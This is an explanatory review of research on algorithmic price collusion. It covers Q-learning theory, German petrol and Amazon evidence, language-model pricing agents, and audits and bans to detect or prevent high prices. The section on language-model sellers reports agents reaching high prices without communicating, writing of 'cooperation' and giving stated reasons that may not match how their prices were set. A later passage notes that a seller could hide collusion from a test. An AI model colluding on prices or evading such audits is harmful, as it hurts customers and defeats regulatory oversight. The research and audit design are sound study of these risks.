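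The firms always charge the same price as each other on this path, so learning never changes the table entries for what to do after a price cut. They would respond to a cut with low prices only because the starting table already favoured low prices. The final strategies form an equilibrium in which undercutting is unprofitable, but the programs did not learn this punishment from experience.

Bertrand and colleagues extended the result to programs that explore. If exploration is rare and the learning rate is small, the programs very probably reach either win-stay, lose-shift or the alternating strategy from step 2. Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the time this takes. In simulations with a discount factor of 0.6, the programs never learned to cooperate when they picked the price that looked worse 20% of the time.

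Optimistic values can arise from ordinary practice, even if a designer doesn't choose them deliberately. Bertrand and colleagues suggest first running the learning algorithm while both players choose at random. In the two-price game, this gives values of 176.5 for the high price and 180 for the low price, whatever last period's prices were. For the state in which both firms charged the low price, 176.5 is above the range that the theorem requires. But two firms that share this table of values and never explore reach win-stay, lose-shift after 22 periods. Bertrand and colleagues also trained a neural network against a random opponent and then against itself, and it moved from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift.

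The starting values that Calvano and colleagues used in 2020 would lead to a different outcome. Each is the value of charging one price forever against a rival that picks prices at random, which in the two-price game is 110 for the high price and 180 for the low price. Two firms that both start with these values and never explore charge the low price for about 240 periods, then alternate between the two prices forever. They don't stay at the high price because its starting value of 110 is too low for them to choose it again after both have charged it.

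The shared table is the main limitation, as Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge. Two separate programs with identical tables would follow the same path while neither explored, so the result could matter to firms that install the same software with the same settings. Once the programs explore separately, their tables diverge and the proof no longer applies. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which separate learners switched between several strategies but played win-stay, lose-shift most often.

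### Locking in a price when exploration ends

Chica and colleagues give each firm its own Q-table instead of a shared one. Their result covers any number of firms and any finite set of prices. The firms remember last period's prices, explore until a deadline, and then always charge the price with the highest Q-value.

In the two-price game, both firms charge high forever after the deadline if two conditions hold for each firm:

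- High has the higher Q-value, both after the last prices before the deadline and after both firms charged high.
- After both firms charged high, the value of charging low is at most 200.

The limit is 200 because the value of charging high moves toward 200 as both firms keep doing so. If the value of charging low stayed at 205, it could eventually become the higher of the two. For the same reason, the limit for the low price is 80, so an entry of 79 was enough to keep both firms at the low price in the self-play example.

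Neither condition requires undercutting to be unprofitable. They concern only what the programs have learned by the deadline, after which the programs never test the other prices again. Chica and colleagues show that the result also holds when epsilon-greedy exploration declines quickly enough, as it did in the 2020 experiments.

They also calculated a minimum probability that lock-in happens when every Q-value starts at zero. During the exploration phase, the firms use logit exploration. The calculation follows a single path, on which every firm happens to charge the same price in every period before the deadline. In each period, the chance that a firm does so is

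1 ÷ (1 + m e<sup>−y/b</sup>)

where m is the number of other prices, y is the value the firm has learned so far for the price on this path, and b is the experimentation parameter. Multiplying these chances over all firms and periods gives the minimum.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and b = 1, the minimum probability of lock-in at the high price in the two-price game is about 2.2%, however late the deadline. For the low price it is about 0.2%, because lower profits reinforce the price more slowly. These figures leave out every other path to lock-in, so high prices are not necessarily eleven times as likely as low ones. With two firms and 15 prices, the minimum can be no higher than 1 in 50,625. The result therefore proves that lock-in can happen but gives very little information about how often it does.

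Two firms locked in at the same price can have quite different strategies:

- On the path from the all-zero table, the firms have learned nothing about how to respond to a price cut. Every entry they would use is still zero, so they would respond at random.
- If high has the highest value after every combination of prices, the firms charge high even after a cut. Chica and colleagues call this naive collusion, and it is an equilibrium only if the high price is already an equilibrium of the one-period game.
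- If low has the highest value after every combination except both high, the firms play grim trigger, which is an equilibrium when they are patient enough.

A firm's record of steady high prices would look the same in all three cases, so price convergence is weaker evidence than convergence to an equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found profitable deviations in nearly every pair, which suggests that the difference matters in practice.

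### When exploration fades or never stops

Memoryless programs can end up at high prices even as exploration fades to zero. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, studied the long-run behaviour of such programs as they stop experimenting, having explored their options sufficiently. The paper derives a formula that gives, from the learning rate and the payoffs, whether they cooperate or defect. It also covers pairs that experiment by different rules. According to Chica and colleagues' summary, cooperation is possible under logit exploration only if the programs learn fast enough.

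The two-price game suggests why the learning rate matters. When both firms charge the low price, a memoryless program estimates the value of the low price at 80 and the high price at 77. If both firms try the high price together, that trial yields an estimate of 10 + 0.95 × 80 = 86 for the high price. One such trial raises the program's stored value from 77 to above 80 only if the learning rate exceeds one third. A program with a lower rate returns to the low price, and later trials in which it alone charges the high price erase the gain. The learning rate can therefore lead the firms to an outcome that is not an equilibrium.

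Programs with constant learning and exploration rates do not settle on any strategy for good, because random fluctuations keep pushing them from one strategy pair to another. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, therefore measured how much time such programs with one period of memory spend on each strategy.

To leave an equilibrium, a program has to reverse the order of its two Q-values in at least one state. This is easiest in the state where the values are closest. Meylahn and Schäfer predict which of two equilibria dominates, always low or win-stay, lose-shift, by comparing the smallest gap in each. Applying the same measure to all three equilibria of the two-price game gives:

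| Strategy of both firms | Smallest gap, no exploration | Smallest gap, ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Always low | 3.0 | 3.05 |
| Grim trigger | 3.0 | 0.59 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1.7 | 0.37 |

Exploration makes grim trigger fragile. If a firm charges the high price during a price war, there is a small chance that its rival will do the same by accident and cooperation will resume, so the high price becomes almost as attractive as the low one. This may be why grim trigger hardly ever appeared in Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations.

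Their rule predicts that the always-low strategy dominates in the two-price game, however patient the firms are. But if the profit when both firms charge high is 12 instead of 10, and ε is 10%, the rule predicts that win-stay, lose-shift dominates once the discount factor exceeds about 0.80.

The rule is a heuristic because it ignores differences in the size of the fluctuations. Meylahn and Schäfer tested it on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning parameters, with ten starting tables for each and 200 million periods per run. It scored 0.85 to 0.95 on a standard accuracy measure, where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5. The tests used discount factors from 0.55 to 0.85, so they did not cover the 0.95 used in the two-price game.

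Programs that explored enough and learned fast enough ended up dividing their time in nearly the same way whatever their starting tables, so the starting values affected only the early part of a run. But when the programs explored little and learned slowly, the differences sometimes persisted even after 200 million periods, which is about 380 years for a firm that reprices once a minute.

### How the state changes which equilibria are stable

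What the programs record can also determine which equilibria they are able to learn. Possnig (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, analysed two firms that choose how much to produce. The learners are actor-critic algorithms, which keep a strategy separately from their value estimates and gradually move it toward whatever looks best. Possnig assumes that the estimates become accurate in the long run, which excludes the outdated estimates behind spontaneous coupling. On average, strategies then follow the equation

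change in strategies = best replies to current strategies − current strategies

Every equilibrium is a resting point of this equation. Possnig proved that the learners have a positive probability of settling at an equilibrium if strategies return to it after a small disturbance. If some small disturbances grow, the learners never settle there.

Without a state, they reach the competitive output with certainty. The outcome can change when both firms observe a state that is either A or B. Possnig compares two ways of updating it from the market price:

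| Current state | Market price | Next state if it records the last price | Next state if a low price switches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | B | A |
| A | Low | A | B |
| B | High | B | B |
| B | Low | A | A |

With the switching rule, competition can be unstable. Suppose the firms produce slightly less in state A than in state B, which makes A more profitable. They need a high price to stay in A and a low price to leave B, so each firm has a reason to produce even less in A and even more in B. If this effect is strong enough, the difference between the states grows and output moves away from the competitive level.

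When the state records only the last price, a low price leads to state A regardless of the current state. The firms' incentives to influence the next state are therefore the same in both states and do not widen the difference. Competition is then stable whenever it is stable without a state.

For some markets and sufficiently patient firms, Possnig shows that the switching rule also creates a collusive equilibrium. The firms produce less than the competitive quantity in A and more in B. A low price in A moves them to B as punishment, and they return only after another low price. That low price is more likely if both firms produce a lot. The learners can reach this equilibrium if it meets a further stability condition. If the state records only the last price, the only symmetric equilibrium in the same markets is the competitive one.

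Both states take only two values, and firms can compute both from public prices. The amount of information a program receives is therefore not enough to predict what it will learn. Possnig (2026), in *Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion*, extends the approach to firms that set prices and derives the conditions under which learners reach a Nash equilibrium. There too, the outcome depends on both market conditions and what the algorithms can monitor.

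These results concern which equilibria learners can reach with positive probability, but that probability could be small. They also don't carry over directly to Q-learners, whose estimates for rarely tried prices may never become accurate.

### Efficient for whom?

Some learning rules select an equilibrium by design. In *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, Bary Pradelski and Peyton Young (2012) proposed a rule for players who see only their own actions and payoffs. A player who is doing well repeats the same action, with occasional experiments. A player whose payoff has fallen and stayed low searches at random and is more likely to settle on actions with higher payoffs. In nearly every game that has an equilibrium in which no player randomizes, the players spend almost all their time at the one with the highest total payoff, provided experiments are rare enough.

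If firms in the two-price game used this rule to choose a price each period, they would mostly charge low, because that is the only equilibrium of the one-period game. The result would be different if each firm used the rule to choose a long-run strategy. Suppose the options are grim trigger and always low, and a firm's payoff is the total profit that follows:

| Own strategy | Rival plays grim trigger | Rival always charges low |
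|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 200 | 77 |
| Always low | 90 | 80 |

Both firms playing grim trigger is an equilibrium, and so is both always charging the low price. A rule that reliably finds the efficient equilibrium would select grim trigger, because the firms earn 400 together instead of 160. It would therefore reliably lead to the monopoly price.

"Efficient" here refers to the players' total payoff, and customers are not players. In Waltman and Kaymak's market, customer surplus, the difference between the most that customers would pay and what they do pay, is half the square of total output:

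| Outcome with two firms | Total output | Price | Total profit | Customer surplus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 18 | 22 | 324 | 162 | 486 |
| Competition | 24 | 16 | 288 | 288 | 576 |
| Price equal to cost | 36 | 4 | 0 | 648 | 648 |

Moving from competition to monopoly earns the firms 36 more and costs their customers 126. Monopoly is the best of the three outcomes for the firms but the worst for firms and customers combined. Bertrand and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers usually see cooperation between agents as desirable, whereas economists see the same behaviour between sellers as harmful.

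## Do pricing agents in real markets behave like the simulated ones?

Field studies have found higher prices in some markets after firms adopted pricing software, but they have not established what the software learned, or whether it learned at all. Researchers usually don't know which algorithms the firms used. In the best-documented market, sellers could see each other's prices almost immediately, so we can infer little from it about learners that can't see their rivals' prices. Q-learning from scratch is too slow to explain what happened there. Language models reach high prices much faster in simulations, partly because they start with knowledge that a Q-learner lacks.

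### German petrol stations

Software that sets petrol prices with machine learning became widely available in Germany in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that margins rose at stations that adopted the software, but only where they had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it.

No public record shows which stations use such software, so the team inferred adoption from prices. In a 2021 working paper with the same title, Assad and colleagues looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these three measures changed within four weeks. They found 3,323 adopters, more than half of which changed their pricing in the spring or summer of 2017. Clark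 and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, describe a later version that also tests how stations respond to oil prices and local weather. It classified about 20% of stations as adopters.

Adopters differed from other stations even before 2017, for example by facing more competition. To separate the software's effect from such differences, the team predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. They reasoned that a brand's head office may subsidise the software for all its stations, whatever the conditions at any one of them.

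In the working paper, stations that were alone in their postcode saw no significant change in their average margin. In postcodes with two stations, the average margin without adoption was about 8.4 cents per litre, and it changed as follows:

| Stations that adopted | Change in margin, cents per litre | Statistically significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| One of two | −0.8 | No |
| Both, whole period | +3.2 | Yes |
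| Both, first six months | +0.6 | No |
| Both, months 7–12 | +1.2 | No |
| Both, after a year | +3.9 | Yes |

The increase of 3.2 cents amounts to 38%, but the estimate is imprecise because both stations adopted in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station postcodes. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 0.8 to 5.6 cents, or 10% to 66%.

Once both stations had adopted, the chance that one cut its price within five minutes of a cut by the other rose by 18 percentage points, but they did not become more likely to follow price increases. In markets without adopters, the station that usually charged more undercut its rival on about three days a month. This practically stopped when both stations had adopted.

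### What the petrol data leave open

If a rival follows a price cut within five minutes, the seller that cut its price first has almost no time to profit from it. The quick responses therefore fit a reward-punishment scheme, but a fixed rule that matches any lower price nearby would also produce them, and it could deter undercutting without any learning.

Assad and colleagues take the year's delay as a sign that the programs learned to collude. They argue that if the programs had failed to learn how to compete, margins would have been high from the start and might have fallen later. That rules out some failures to learn but not all, because the sellers that Baek and colleagues modelled can also raise their prices together gradually, without any punishment.

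The researchers could not settle the question by inspecting the software. Vendors mention neural networks and machine learning but publish few details. The fullest description came from a2i Systems, a Danish company whose program predicts outcomes from data that include rivals' prices, and it contained no mention of Q-learning or deliberate experiments. A German trade magazine had reported that a2i's software was available in Germany, but the company told the researchers it had never been active there. The researchers also could not observe whether competing stations used the same product.

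German fuel stations must report every price change within a minute, and websites and apps publish the new prices at once. This corresponds to perfect monitoring in the simulations. The study therefore covers only sellers that can respond to their rivals' prices, and it cannot show whether margins would have risen if those prices had been hidden.

### Amazon sellers and designed price cycles

On Amazon's marketplace, pricing software first made prices fall. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* reports that sellers who started using repricing tools cut their prices by about 17%, and that market prices fell by almost 10%.

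Software companies then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to encourage competitors to raise theirs. When a seller adopted one in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by an average of 11.4%. If both averages applied to the same product, this rise would roughly cancel the earlier fall.

Resetting produces cycles that resemble the Edgeworth cycles in Klein's simulations, where prices fall step by step and then jump. The companies designed this behaviour, whereas Klein's Q-learners found it by trial and error. The data best fit a model in which sellers choose a pricing strategy and then delegate pricing to it. This model implies that the average price over a cycle is the monopoly price. Cycles were fairly rare, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool.

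*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Calzolari and Hanspach that 27% of repricing companies describe their algorithms as self-learning. This is a share of companies, not of sellers, and "self-learning" covers many methods besides Q-learning.

### Can an algorithm learn quickly enough?

The Q-learners in the 2020 experiments needed between 400,000 and several million periods to settle. Each period must be long enough for customers to respond to the price, because the program learns from the resulting profit. If a period lasts an hour, a million periods take 114 years. Margins at the German stations rose after about one year, or fewer than 9,000 hourly periods.

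Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested whether a more modern algorithm, soft actor-critic, learns faster. It replaces the Q-table with two neural networks. Given last period's prices, the critic estimates the value of each price the program could set, and the actor produces a probability distribution from which the program draws its next price. Updating the estimate for one price also changes the estimates for similar prices, which doesn't happen in a Q-table. The program also learns from batches of past observations instead of only the latest one.

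Exploration is part of what the actor learns. If σ(p | s) is the probability density of price p in state s, the actor tries to maximise the average of

Q(s, p) − τ log σ(p | s)

The second term rewards a more spread-out distribution, and the algorithm adjusts its weight τ to keep overall randomness near a target. The algorithm can therefore experiment less in states where one price is clearly best and more in states where the best price is still uncertain. It also maximises average profit per period, which avoids the need for a discount factor for very short periods.

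Frick ran 100 simulations of the two-firm market from the 2020 experiments, with continuous prices instead of a grid. Each program saw last period's prices and its own profits. After 50,000 periods, or just under six years if each lasts an hour, the profit gain ranged from 10% to 60% and averaged about 30%. Two firms that chose prices at random would have reached about 40%, so a high profit gain in this market is weak evidence of coordination.

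To look for punishment, Frick froze the policies and forced one program to make the most profitable one-period price cut. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests. In those cases, the rival lowered its price for one period before both prices gradually recovered. When Frick repeated the cut for five periods, 83% of the unprofitable cuts remained unprofitable. In three quarters of all tests, the cut either lost money or raised average profit over 100 periods by less than 0.02%, a threshold equal to about 2% of one period's profit.

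These results do not show conclusively that the programs learned to punish undercutting. After only 10,000 periods, the price cut was unprofitable in 41% of tests, although prices were then close to the competitive level. Near that level, undercutting gains little even if the rival never responds, so a program can pass the test without having learned to punish. Frick also did not compute exact best replies, so longer deviations might still have been profitable, as they were for nearly all the Q-learners that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested.

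More firms made coordination harder. With three firms, the average profit gain was about 25%, and the price cut was unprofitable in 30% of tests. With four, it took about 100,000 periods before punishment made a sizable share of price cuts unprofitable.

Frick reports that another modern method, proximal policy optimisation, reached profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods, or seven months of hourly pricing, which is comparable to the delay in Germany. But these programs charged high prices whatever their rivals did, so the method that reached high prices fastest in Frick's experiments did not produce collusion in the reward-punishment sense.

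### Training in advance

A firm could avoid years of costly learning by training its program in a simulation and then using the frozen policy in the market. The re-matching experiments showed that such policies often fail to keep prices high when paired with programs they were not trained against. Normann and colleagues tested a frozen policy against people.

In their experiment, two firms sell the same product at a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Production costs nothing, and 60 simulated customers buy from the cheaper firm if its price is at most 4. After each period, the game continues with 95% probability. A Q-learner trained against other algorithms in this market had learned a version of win-stay, lose-shift, in which it charges 4 if both firms charged 4 or both charged 1 in the previous period, and charges 1 otherwise.

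Undercutting this program does not pay:

- if both firms charge 4, each earns 120 per period;
- a firm that charges 3 instead earns 180, but if both then charge 1 in the next period, it earns only 30. With next period's profit weighted by 0.95, the two periods are worth 208.5, compared with 234 for keeping the price at 4.

The experiment divided 300 participants equally among three groups. The first group set prices without help, the second could hand all decisions in a game to the program, and the third could receive its recommendations and override them. Each participant played five repeated games. The researchers told those with access to the program that it could raise their profits.

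Between 45% and 86% of participants adopted the program, depending on the group and the game. Adoption was higher when participants could override the program, but it declined with experience in both groups. Prices in the first game were highest when participants could delegate fully. By the last game, the group without the program had significantly higher prices than either of the other groups.

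Normann and colleagues attribute the decline to participants who kept overriding the program or undercutting it. A firm that uses the program sells nothing in the period when its rival undercuts it and earns little during the punishment that follows, which makes the program less attractive to adopt. The program sustained the monopoly price of 4 against copies of itself, so the lower prices came from how people used it.

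### When designers choose their own settings

Simulations usually give every firm the same learning rate and exploration schedule. Competitors seeking to maximise their own profits might choose different settings. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) models this choice as a game between two designers of Q-learning programs.

Each designer chose a learning rate, a constant exploration rate and a discount factor, with ten options for each. That gave 1,000 designs per firm and a million pairs. The researchers ran every pair 40 times for 40,000 periods in a market with seven prices, where each program saw only its rival's last price. Each program's Q-table had 49 entries, so each entry received about 800 updates on average. A designer's payoff was the average profit over the whole run, so it reflected any profit lost during learning.

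The designers' game had a single Nash equilibrium, in which both designers chose the same settings and prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. Some pairs of settings were Pareto optimal, meaning that no change could help one firm without hurting the other. Among these, the highly collusive pairs all gave the two firms different settings. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that designers must coordinate their choices to reach such outcomes. They call this coordination "orchestration" and regard it as explicit collusion.

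This result makes it less likely that firms would independently choose settings that produce very high prices, but the equilibrium assumes that each designer finds the best reply to the other's settings, which a real competitor would probably keep secret. Firms might instead leave a product's default settings unchanged. Assad and colleagues quote one petrol-pricing vendor as saying that 80–90% of station owners do not customise or interfere with its software's default operation. A supplier could then determine the settings of several competitors that have made no agreement with each other.

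### A common supplier

Competitors that buy pricing software from the same supplier may not be independent. In the two-price game, a program that controlled both firms and maximised their joint profit would charge the high price for both. It would not need to learn a punishment, because neither firm could undercut the other. Separate copies for each firm could still produce matching prices if they used the same data and rules.

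The evidence on rental housing concerns this kind of arrangement. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) cites work by Calder-Wang and Kim that links common rental-pricing software, including RealPage's products, to higher US apartment rents during economic recoveries. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) describes the same work as showing that a common algorithm takes competitors' profits into account.

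*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* adds evidence from electricity markets, where competing battery operators delegate their bidding to outside companies. The companies' software produces a whole schedule of offers instead of one price. The results are consistent with a shared provider turning common information about scarcity into correlated bids. Bids can become correlated this way without repeated punishment or convergence to an equilibrium of the repeated game.

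High prices under a common supplier are therefore poor evidence that independent learners collude. A proof that separate learners reach the competitive price would also not guarantee competitive prices in a market where one company sets several firms' prices. As Clark and Ershov note, the German data do not show whether stations share an algorithm or use different ones.

### Language models as sellers

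A language model can set prices from written instructions without learning the market by trial and error. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer placed GPT-4 agents in the two-firm market of the 2020 experiments for 300 periods. Each agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit, a record of recent periods and its own short notes. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level without communication between the agents. The size of the rise depended on seemingly harmless differences in the wording of the instructions. The agents' notes included concerns about price wars.

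Lee extended the market to four firms and used the cheapest models from four providers (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model), with reasoning set to the minimum. In every period, each agent saw its latest notes and the last 20 periods of all four firms' prices and its own sales and profits. It knew its unit cost but not the demand function or its rivals' profits, and it could not send messages.

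With four firms, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods and measured the outcome over the last 50. A run counted as settled if at most five of those periods contained a price change. These are eight of the eleven combinations:

| Sellers | Average price | Average profit gain | Settled runs, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
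| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

In 14 of the 20 runs, the GPT sellers' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying. Customers in these markets were worse off on average than under a monopoly, although the firms earned less than they would have by competing. GPT's negative profit gain therefore does not mean that its sellers competed hard.

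Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average profit gain was 31% across all mixed markets and 40% across single-model markets, but the difference was not statistically significant. Results for particular mixtures are also tentative, because none of the seven differences remained significant under Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons. Lee cites a study by Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors in which pairs of models from different providers, choosing quantities, colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Using different providers therefore seems to protect less against collusion than Bichler and colleagues' results for mixed bandit algorithms might suggest.

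### High prices without much retaliation

Lee's agents responded to each other mainly at the beginning. When a rival newly undercut them, Gemini and Claude each cut their price about half the time during periods 2–30, but only 22% and 18% of the time later, respectively. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, DeepSeek charged about six cents less on average and had a profit gain of 87%, compared with 59% for Gemini.

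Lee did not force any price cuts or calculate best replies, so the experiment does not show whether undercutting would have raised a firm's profit in a typical run. In some runs, however, the agents clearly missed a profitable price cut. Four of the 20 all-Gemini markets stayed at a price of 3.00, far above the monopoly price, and each firm earned about 0.034 per period. With Lee's demand function, a firm that cut its price to 2.00 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned about 0.49 in that period, 14 times as much. The agents nevertheless described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

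An agent can use collusive language without having a strategy that makes high prices an equilibrium. Lee also warns that a model's stated reasons may not match the process that produced its price.

### Why these agents are not independent learners

The parameters of the language models in Lee's experiment, unlike the entries in a Q-table, did not change while the market ran. The models adapted only through the 20-period record and their notes, so theorems about shrinking learning rates or visits to every table entry do not apply to them. In this respect a language model resembles a frozen policy, but its state contains much more information than last period's two prices.

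Their opening prices were not independent either. Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 and Claude sellers at exactly 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. None of them had seen a rival's price yet, so hiding rivals' prices could not have prevented the matching openings. Copies of one model share parameters, so nearly identical instructions can lead them to the same choice without communication.

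Training on human writing also gives language models ideas that a Q-learner would have to discover from profits, if it could. DeepSeek referred to a price war in its notes for 53% of its decisions, and Gemini did so for 26%. Gemini and Claude used words such as "cooperate" and "coordinate" in about half of their notes. The agents may therefore recognise a familiar kind of market and choose a high price before they have evidence that it is profitable there.

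This helps explain why the speed objection is weak for language models. Claude's markets settled on a price within 10 to 15 periods, compared with 50,000 periods in Frick's simulations and far more in the original Q-learning experiments. But the markets stuck at 3.00 show that agents can agree on a price quickly without learning a punishment scheme as quickly.

Lee's agents always saw their rivals' past prices, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of shared training from the effect of that information. Separating them would require running the same models with and without the price record. If prices stayed high without it, retaliation against observed price cuts could not be the reason. The more likely explanations would be matching starting prices, similar habits or a failure to look for better prices.

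## What tests and rules could detect or prevent high prices?

No single rule covers every way pricing programs reach high prices. Barring programs from responding to their rivals would prevent punishment schemes, but not the learning failures that keep blind and memoryless learners at high prices. An audit of how much profit a seller passed up can catch both, although it needs a lot of data and a good estimate of the seller's costs. Online platforms can lower some prices by steering customers to cheaper sellers. Competition law in the United States and Europe mostly covers contact or agreement between firms, which are both absent when programs learn separately.

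### Barring programs from using rivals' prices

Harrington proposes banning certain pricing algorithms outright, whether or not firms have communicated. Investigators can in principle observe a program's strategy, whereas courts cannot observe a manager's. In Harrington's example, two firms choose between a competitive price and a higher one. In every stable pair of algorithms that keeps the price high, each firm's price depends on its rival's past prices. The proposal would therefore ban algorithms that use rivals' past prices in that market. Harrington does not recommend this particular ban for real markets.

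The ban would rule out grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift, and leave the competitive price as the only equilibrium of the two-price game. But Q-learners often don't reach an equilibrium. The ban would turn the programs in the 2020 experiments into blind or memoryless learners, and both kinds can settle on prices well above the competitive price.

Such a ban could even keep prices up. Programs that know their rivals' prices can work out what they would have earned by charging something else, and this restored competition among memoryless programs. Wu and Zeevi's informed sellers also reached the competitive price by including rivals' past prices in their demand estimates. Harrington regards using rivals' prices to estimate demand as legitimate and objects only to using them to influence what rivals charge later, but both uses can rely on the same data.

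Programs can also find substitutes for a banned input. Harrington compares this to lending, where a model that is not given an applicant's race may infer it from address and income. In experiments by Calzolari and colleagues, programs that were given only the market price still achieved a profit gain of 76%.

### Searching a program for punishment

Harrington suggests that investigators can find out whether a program has a banned property by reading it or by testing it. They can read a Q-learner's strategy from its table, but a neural network's code reveals little about how it sets prices. To test a program, they can feed it different rival prices, keep costs and demand the same, and record its responses.

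To decide which properties of pricing algorithms to ban, Harrington would simulate many markets and look for properties that accompany high prices but not competitive ones. Researchers would then rerun the simulations with those properties banned to check whether high prices become rarer and competitive prices stay the same.

Lowering the price after a rival's cut would be a poor property to test for, because a competitive seller also does this if it expects the cut to last. In the market from the demand-estimation examples, a firm with no costs sells 1 − p + 0.5r at price p if its rival charges r. Its best price is 0.75 if it expects the rival to charge 1, and 0.70 if it expects 0.80.

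Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, raise further objections to testing with simulated inputs. Investigators can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and real markets may produce different ones. A seller could also hide collusive behaviour from the test, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' true emissions from regulators. Hartline, Long and Zhang instead propose auditing the data that a program records while in use.

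### Auditing a seller's regret

The audit checks whether a seller's prices were good replies to the market it faced. It measures the seller's swap regret, which is how much more the seller could have earned on average by replacing each price it used, wherever it used it, with the best alternative for that price. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* defines a seller as competitive if its swap regret shrinks to zero over time. Any seller can meet this standard, whatever its rivals do, by using known algorithms that guarantee it.

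Sellers may still react to shared information. Hotels in a business district can all charge more on weekdays, for example, because demand is higher then. The audit works as follows:

1. For every period, the seller supplies its price, its sales and the probability with which its program would have chosen each available price. It does not hand over its code or its rivals' prices.
2. The auditor estimates what each price would have sold. For the price charged, the estimate is actual sales divided by the probability of choosing that price. For every other price, it is zero. Over many periods, these estimates average out to the true figures.
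3. For each price p and each alternative q, the auditor calculates the average gain from charging q whenever the program chose p. Adding up the largest gain for each p gives the estimated swap regret.
4. The auditor repeats the calculation for every plausible unit cost and keeps the lowest result.
5. The auditor adds a margin of error. The seller passes if the total is at most twice a target level.

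In the example market, suppose the rival always charges 1, while the seller charges 1 with 90% probability and 0.75 with 10% probability. The seller sells 0.75 units at the lower price, so the auditor's estimate of sales at that price is 7.5 in a tenth of the periods and zero in the rest, which averages 0.75. Switching from 1 to 0.75 would have raised profit from 0.50 to about 0.56 in 90% of periods, so the seller's swap regret is about 0.056. The seller fails the audit if the target is 0.02, because the limit is then 0.04.

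An audit of ordinary regret would miss some high prices. For example, the two sellers who alternated between prices of 3 and 8 each had no ordinary regret but a swap regret of 0.5. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) prove in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that such cases can arise even when neither seller has private information about demand.

The swap-regret audit also identifies which seller is responsible when one exploits the other's learning algorithm. In the earlier example, the learner that settled on a price of 5 has no swap regret and passes the audit. The rival that led it there has a swap regret of 1.125, because charging 3 every time would have earned it more.

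### How much data the audit needs

The 2024 version of the audit requires sellers to keep trying every price, which a seller can do by sometimes choosing at random. With 15 prices, choosing uniformly at random in 1.5% of periods gives each price a probability of at least 0.1%.

The 2025 version allows sellers to skip prices, but makes the least favourable assumption, that a skipped price would have sold as much as the next lower price the seller might have charged. Even a competitive seller therefore fails if it never varies its price. In the example market, a seller who charges the competitive price of 2/3 sells 2/3 of a unit and earns 0.44. The auditor would have to assume that the seller could have sold just as much at a price of 1 and earned 0.67.

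Guaranteeing a reliable result takes a very large number of periods. For the two-price seller described above, the 2024 formula gives about 12 million periods at 95% confidence. For 15 prices, each with a probability of at least 1%, it gives about 100 billion. These figures are upper bounds, and a better statistical test might need far less data. The 2025 paper recommends the method mainly for online markets with frequent sales.

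The random prices might themselves bring prices down. Hansen and colleagues' bandit sellers stayed near the competitive price when they chose prices at random 1% of the time. Random pricing does not work for all programs, since memoryless Q-learners can keep prices high even when they choose prices at random in 10% of periods.

### When the auditor doesn't know the costs

A high price can look competitive if the auditor overestimates the seller's costs. The seller in the example has no costs, and the monopoly price for such firms is 1. If each unit cost firms 0.5, 1 would be the competitive price, since it would be the best reply to a rival charging 1. If the auditor assumes that cost, the seller's estimated swap regret falls from 0.056 to about 0.006, and the seller could pass the test.

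The 2025 paper found the same problem with two memoryless Q-learners, whose unit costs were 0.1 and 0.2. They mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the 0.50 and 0.55 of the most profitable competitive outcome. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a regret limit of 0.006, the seller would pass if the auditor considered a cost of 0.3 plausible. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* acknowledges these false negatives as a weakness of the method.

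This comparison leaves out the margin of error. The programs explored in only 1% of periods, and that exploration was spread over 19 prices. After a million periods, the formula gives a margin of error of about 150, while the sellers' profits were below 0.2. These sellers would therefore fail the complete audit at any assumed cost, but so would a competitive seller that explored as rarely.

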